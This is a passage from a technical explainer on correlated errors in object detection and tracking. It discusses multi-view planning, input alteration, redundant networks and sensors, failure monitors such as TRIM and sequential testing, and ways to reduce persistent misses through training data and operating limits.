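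The robot also uses the model to choose its route. It calculates how much a picture from each position would reduce its uncertainty and samples routes through the promising positions. For each route, it adds a penalty for travel to the expected penalty for a wrong decision, then picks the route with the lowest total. In simulation, Velez and colleagues compared this planner with the existing planner RTBSS, which could use only the independent part of the model. In the table, precision is the share of accepted objects that were real.

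| Simulated search | Planner | Precision | Recall | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One door | with correlation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 55 m |
| | independent views | 0.45 | 0.58 | 48 m |
| Four doors | with correlation | 0.53 | 0.76 | 138 m |
| | independent views | 0.70 | 0.66 | 161 m |
| One sign | with correlation | 0.24 | 0.47 | 20 m |
| | independent views | 0.20 | 0.40 | 18 m |
| Two signs | with correlation | 0.93 | 0.72 | 34 m |
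| | independent views | 0.54 | 0.43 | 23 m |

The door searches used the 3-metre rule and 50 trials each, and the sign searches used the learned version and 20 trials each. With two signs, the independent planner gave too much weight to pictures from neighbouring positions, became too confident and made more mistakes. With one sign, the differences were within sampling error. With four doors, the new planner found more doors but also accepted more false ones.

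The comparison favours the new planner in two ways. RTBSS could only move on a 2.5-metre grid, which Velez and colleagues think explains part of the difference in the one-door search. The simulator also generated detections from the learned observation model, so the new planner's assumptions fitted the simulated world unusually well.

Trials on a real robotic wheelchair compared the new planner with a greedy rule that always goes to the most informative position, however far away it is. In ten searches for a door, the new planner had a precision and recall of 0.70 and travelled 92 metres on average, while the greedy rule had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.60 and travelled 154 metres. In five searches for a sign, the greedy rule made no mistakes but travelled 103 metres on average, while the new planner travelled 35 metres with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.80. These trials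 show that the new planner saves travel, but they did not include the independent planner, so they cannot show how much of the new planner's accuracy comes from modelling correlation.

Weighting views by position helps with errors that depend on position, such as a reflection in a glass door that is visible from only one side. It does not help with a door that the detector misses from every position, since even the learned version treats a miss from a distant viewpoint as new evidence. The robot also plans extra views only after the detector has reported an object, so it plans none for a door that the detector never reports.

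A car has less choice of viewpoint. At 50 km/h it moves 3 metres in about a fifth of a second, but if it is heading straight for a distant pedestrian, its viewing angle barely changes. A distance rule tuned for doors would count far too many of the car's frames as new observations.

In *Nonmyopic View Planning for Active Object Detection*, Atanasov, Sankaran and colleagues (2013) used a depth camera mounted on a robot's wrist to view an object from different positions. Planning several views ahead worked better than choosing only the next best view, and much better than relying on a single view. They added a fixed penalty for every measurement so that the robot would not keep measuring from one place forever. The penalty limits the number of measurements, whereas the mixture model reduces how much each repeated measurement counts.

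### Spacing frames and altering the input

If the correlation between errors fades quickly, a system can leave gaps between the frames it uses. With p = 0.01 and a = 0.9, the probability that the detector misses an object in all five frames is 0.0066 for neighbouring frames and 0.00015 for frames spaced a second apart. The probability of missing it in all 41 frames recorded during those four seconds is also 0.00015, so the improvement comes from the longer period, and the spacing only saves computing time. A longer window also delays the response, and in four seconds a car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres.

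Software engineers have tried changing a program's input deliberately instead of waiting for it to change. Ammann and Knight (1988), in *Data diversity*, proposed running the same program on altered versions of its input. An early version of their paper, printed in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), explains that this might work because programs often fail only in special cases, so a slightly different input that should produce the same result may not trigger the failure.

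They describe two ways to use this. In a retry block, the program runs once and an acceptance test checks the result. If the result fails, the system alters the input and runs the program again, until a result passes or time runs out. In an N-copy system, several copies of the program run in parallel on slightly different inputs and then vote.

Let Q be the probability that an altered input fails, given that the original failed. Q differs from fault to fault and also depends on where in the failure region the original input lies. With a perfect acceptance test, the chance that the program fails and n retries fail as well is

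P = p × average of Qⁿ.

This has the same form as the formula for objects of unequal difficulty. Suppose 90% of failures lie in small regions with Q = 0.1, and the other 10% lie in regions so large that every altered input also fails. Three retries then remove about 90% of all failures, but further retries remove almost none of the rest.

Ammann and Knight tested the idea on programs that process radar tracks. They moved each radar point to a random place on a small circle around it, reasoning that radar measurements are imprecise anyway. The coordinates ranged from −40 to 40, and the circles had a radius of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Larger circles made the program more likely to work on the altered input. At a radius of 0.01, the method worked well for one of three faults and poorly for another.

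The size of the failure regions explains the difference. In the two published cross-sections, neither region had any working inputs inside it, but one was much larger than the other. The larger region was mapped with test points 0.2 apart, while the smaller one needed points a millionth apart. A tiny change to an input easily moves it out of the smaller region but hardly moves it within the larger one.

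Earlier researchers had proposed a scheme even closer to multi-frame voting, in which two versions of a program read data from adjacent moments in the hope that they would not fail together. Ammann and Knight pointed out that an algorithm can alter the input directly instead of waiting for the next moment. In *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991) put faults into commercial software and found that they could also detect errors effectively by comparing its outputs on different versions of the input.

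For an object detector, the equivalent is to shift, brighten or enlarge the image and run the network again. A retry block is poorly suited to this because it needs a test that recognises a failed result, and a detection list without pedestrians looks the same whether the road is empty or the detector has missed someone. The system would therefore have to process several versions of every image and decide how many detections are enough to report a pedestrian, trading misses against false alarms.

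Altering the input is most useful when a miss comes from an isolated discontinuity in the detector's output or a score close to the threshold. A video from a moving car already contains many small alterations, so if the detector has missed a pedestrian through ten frames of motion and sensor noise, shifting the image by another pixel is unlikely to help. Enlarging a distant pedestrian or brightening a dark one is a bigger change and has a better chance. If the detector misses a truck because its shape is unfamiliar, none of these changes address the cause.

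### Different networks and different sensors

A second network may detect what the first one misses if it has different weaknesses. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often this happens with small image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on two public datasets, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), and varied whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and the method for setting initial weights.

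| Training data | Error correlation, letters | Error correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Even pairs that differed in all three respects had error correlations of 0.58 and 0.65. By the earlier definition of correlation, two networks with the same error rate p and error correlation ρ are both wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p).

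The letter-recognition networks trained on separate data were each wrong about 10.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1% of images, but a correlation of 0.58 between their errors raises this to 6.5%.

For small p, the second term dominates and is roughly ρp. Adding a second network therefore reduces failures by a factor of at most about 1/ρ, however good each network is. Even with a correlation of 0.01, two networks that each fail once in 10,000 images fail together about once in a million images, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

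Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. Among images where both were most confident, the error correlation was 0.99 or higher for every pair, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Some of these images may have had wrong labels. Among the most uncertain images, the correlation for the most diverse pairs fell to 0.27 on letters and 0.23 on photographs. A system that runs a second network only when the first is unsure would use it where it helps most, but would not catch the confident errors that the networks share.

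They next trained pairs of networks to avoid each other's mistakes. With a strong penalty for shared errors, correlation on the letters fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty brought correlation to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. Low correlation is not a sensible goal by itself, because networks can achieve it by making additional, different mistakes.

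Adding more networks did not solve the problem. Five networks trained separately on the letters were each wrong on about 9% of images, and all five were wrong on about 4%. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only about six images in a million.

Changing the view lowered correlation much more than changing the network. In another experiment, five networks each classified the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and their average error correlation was 0.24. This is not directly comparable with the earlier result because the task was harder and the networks were less accurate. All five still failed on about 3% of digits, roughly 30 times the share expected from their individual error rates if errors were independent, possibly because a badly written digit can be hard to read from every angle.

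These were small image classifiers, not road-user detectors, and Gottschalk and colleagues note that the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Sensors based on different physics should help most when the cause of an error affects only one of them. Low sun can blind a camera but not a radar, and a lidar supplies its own light, so it can detect a person in a dark coat at night. But a parked van hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar. And if the training data for all sensors come from the same drives, a vehicle missing from those drives is unfamiliar to every network.

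Measuring a low correlation also takes a lot of data. If each of two channels fails once in a thousand images, their correlation must be well below 0.001 for them to fail together at most once in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues show that establishing this takes about as many images as testing the combined system directly, which by the rule of three requires three million independent images without a joint failure. Redundancy may make a system safer, but engineers cannot use it to avoid most of the testing unless they have another reason to believe that errors are nearly independent. The three-module rail design has the same problem.

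*Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, describes an airport sign detector that uses two deliberately different networks. One has 19 layers in its main part and processes each image in a single stage. The other has 50 layers and first proposes regions that might contain a sign. Different people developed the networks in different programming languages, using training images from two flight simulators. A safety monitor compares the results and marks the output as invalid if the networks name different signs or if their boxes overlap too little.

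If one network misses a sign that the other reports, the monitor detects the mismatch, and the system can warn the pilot that its output is unreliable. If both networks miss the sign, there is no mismatch to detect, so the monitor's value depends on how often they miss the same sign. In the letter experiment, only separate training data, one of the three differences, lowered the correlation much, and most of the correlation remained.

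### Models and monitors that use several frames

A network that processes several frames together can use movement, as Onal and Chen pointed out. For example, it might recognise a person in a dark coat walking past a dark hedge, even though no single frame shows a clear outline. This could make some hard objects detectable, but only if they move and the training data contain similar cases.

A cheaper option is to leave the detector unchanged and train a second program to recognise when the detector is failing. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) did this for a lidar detector, using driving scenes from the public nuScenes dataset. Their monitor reads the detector's activations, which are the numbers it calculates between input and output. The monitor condenses these into 3,200 statistics per frame, such as averages and maxima, and passes the statistics from a short sequence of frames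 to a small neural network. That network estimates the probability that the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

The dataset has labels for two frames a second. With otherwise identical settings, lengthening the window had the following effect:

| Frames | Time covered | Ranking score (AUROC) | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
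|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single frame | 0.679 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 0.694 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 0.692 | 0.827 |
| 6 | 2.5 s | 0.697 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 3.5 s | 0.697 | 0.774 |

The ranking score is the probability that the monitor scores a random frame with a miss higher than a random frame without one. Guessing would get 0.5. The last column shows the share of frames without a miss that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of frames with one. Going from one frame to eight lowered this share from 0.826 to 0.774, though not steadily. Nearly all the improvement in the ranking score came with the second frame.

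About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so at 95% recall the eight-frame monitor would raise about 4.5 false alarms for every correct one. A car could not brake for every alarm, and Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor only as one source of evidence among several. Their best version read only two layers of the detector, used four frames, and reduced the false alarm rate to 0.759.

A simpler monitor, which flagged likely errors when the detector's highest confidence score was low, did worse than guessing, with a ranking score of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, which makes a high top score more likely. Averaging the confidence score over four frames did not help, and the ranking score fell to 0.423.

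The monitor also predicted future misses about as well as it detected current ones, with ranking scores of 0.697 at half a second ahead and 0.687 at 1.5 seconds. It may have detected worsening conditions. But Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that persistent errors could also contribute to these scores, since a monitor can predict a lasting miss just by detecting it now.

Such a monitor can in principle catch errors that voting cannot, because a detector that misses an object in every frame may still have unusual activations. But the monitor is trained on labelled misses, so it may fail to recognise a kind of miss that is not among them. It also indicates only that the detector has missed something in the corridor, not what the object is.

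Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, designed an alarm with a mathematical guarantee. It watches a tracker that follows one object through a video. In each frame i it measures the tracking quality Mᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares it with a minimum acceptable quality ε. The evidence for failure starts at 1, and after t frames it is

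Xₜ = (1 + λ₁(ε − M₁)) × (1 + λ₂(ε − M₂)) × … × (1 + λₜ(ε − Mₜ)).

X grows after a poor frame and shrinks or stays the same after a good one. The factor λᵢ sets how strongly frame i counts, and it must depend only on earlier frames. The system raises an alert when X reaches 1/α, where α is now the permitted probability of a false alert, so the threshold is 10 for α = 0.1. With ε = 0.55 and the largest allowed λ, a frame of quality 0 multiplies X by 1.5, so a complete failure takes at least six frames to trigger an alert. If quality is only slightly too low, at 0.45, an alert takes at least 27 frames.

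This guarantee holds even if frames are dependent, as long as the expected quality in every frame, given everything that happened before, is at least ε. Each new factor then averages at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that X ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This limit covers the whole video, so the system can check for an alert after every frame and still keep the chance of a false alert to at most α.

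But persistent errors violate the requirement. Suppose quality is 0 in a miss and 1 in a hit, with p = 0.01 and a = 0.9. Average quality is 0.99, well above the minimum of 0.55, but the expected quality of the frame after a miss is only 0.1. By the test's definition the tracker has then failed, so an alert would be correct even if the object were about to reappear. The method therefore allows frames to depend on each other in any way that keeps expected quality acceptable from frame to frame, and treats a lasting run of errors as the failure to detect.

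The guarantee also doesn't cover failures that the test misses or detects late. In trials with two trackers and 50 videos from each of four datasets, false alerts stayed below the permitted 10%, but the average delay ranged from 21 to 178 frames, or about 0.9 to 5.9 seconds at the videos' frame rates. Setting λ from a longer stretch of past frames could add to the delay, especially in long videos.

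In these trials, Monroy Muñoz and colleagues measured tracking quality by comparing the tracker's box with a hand-labelled one. A car on the road has no such labels and would have to use an internal signal, such as how closely the image matches the tracker's stored picture of the object. The guarantee would then apply to that signal, which may not reflect the true tracking quality. In a video of a sheep, the tracker drifted off the animal while its best match score stayed high, so the test based on that score never raised an alert. A test of tracking also cannot begin until the system has found the object.

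### Removing the cause

Training data for permanently hard objects can prevent misses that voting cannot. In the earlier example, these objects account for half of all misses. If new data make half of these objects detectable, the chance of five misses in a row falls from 0.005 to 0.0025. If developers instead halve the miss rate on ordinary objects, the average miss rate improves by the same amount, but the chance of five misses in a row stays at 0.005. Developers should therefore look for new training examples among the objects with the longest runs of misses, even if scattered misses are more numerous.

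The improvement may not last when the surroundings change. Velez and colleagues trained their door detector on about 1,400 images with doors and 2,000 without, taken from many indoor areas. In the building used for testing, the detector raised many false alarms on structures absent from the training images. They note that retraining would help there, but that the problem recurs in each new environment.

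An alternative is to use the system only where the data are adequate. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote their sign detector's operating conditions into its data requirements, including three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, distances from 10 to 16 metres, and ranges for the camera's height and sideways position. They label each image with the conditions it covers, and a software tool charts how many images meet each requirement. Night is not one of the listed conditions, so a careful operator would switch the system off after dark.

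The images need to cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately, because a detector might work in snow and at dusk but fail in snow at dusk. The list allows 1,296 combinations of airport, weather, time, distance, height and sideways position, but four well-chosen images could include every item on it at least once.

Restricting use can be very effective against a known common cause. In the earlier glare example, if frames are otherwise independent, the chance of five misses in a row is about 0.006, and almost all of that comes from the 1% of the time with glare. Without those periods, it would be 10⁻¹⁰. To avoid them, the car needs a way to recognise glare that still works when the camera is blinded. It could calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, then slow down or hand over control before turning into the light. A similar calculation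 can't predict a truck of unfamiliar shape, and an operator can't exclude one from a public road in advance.
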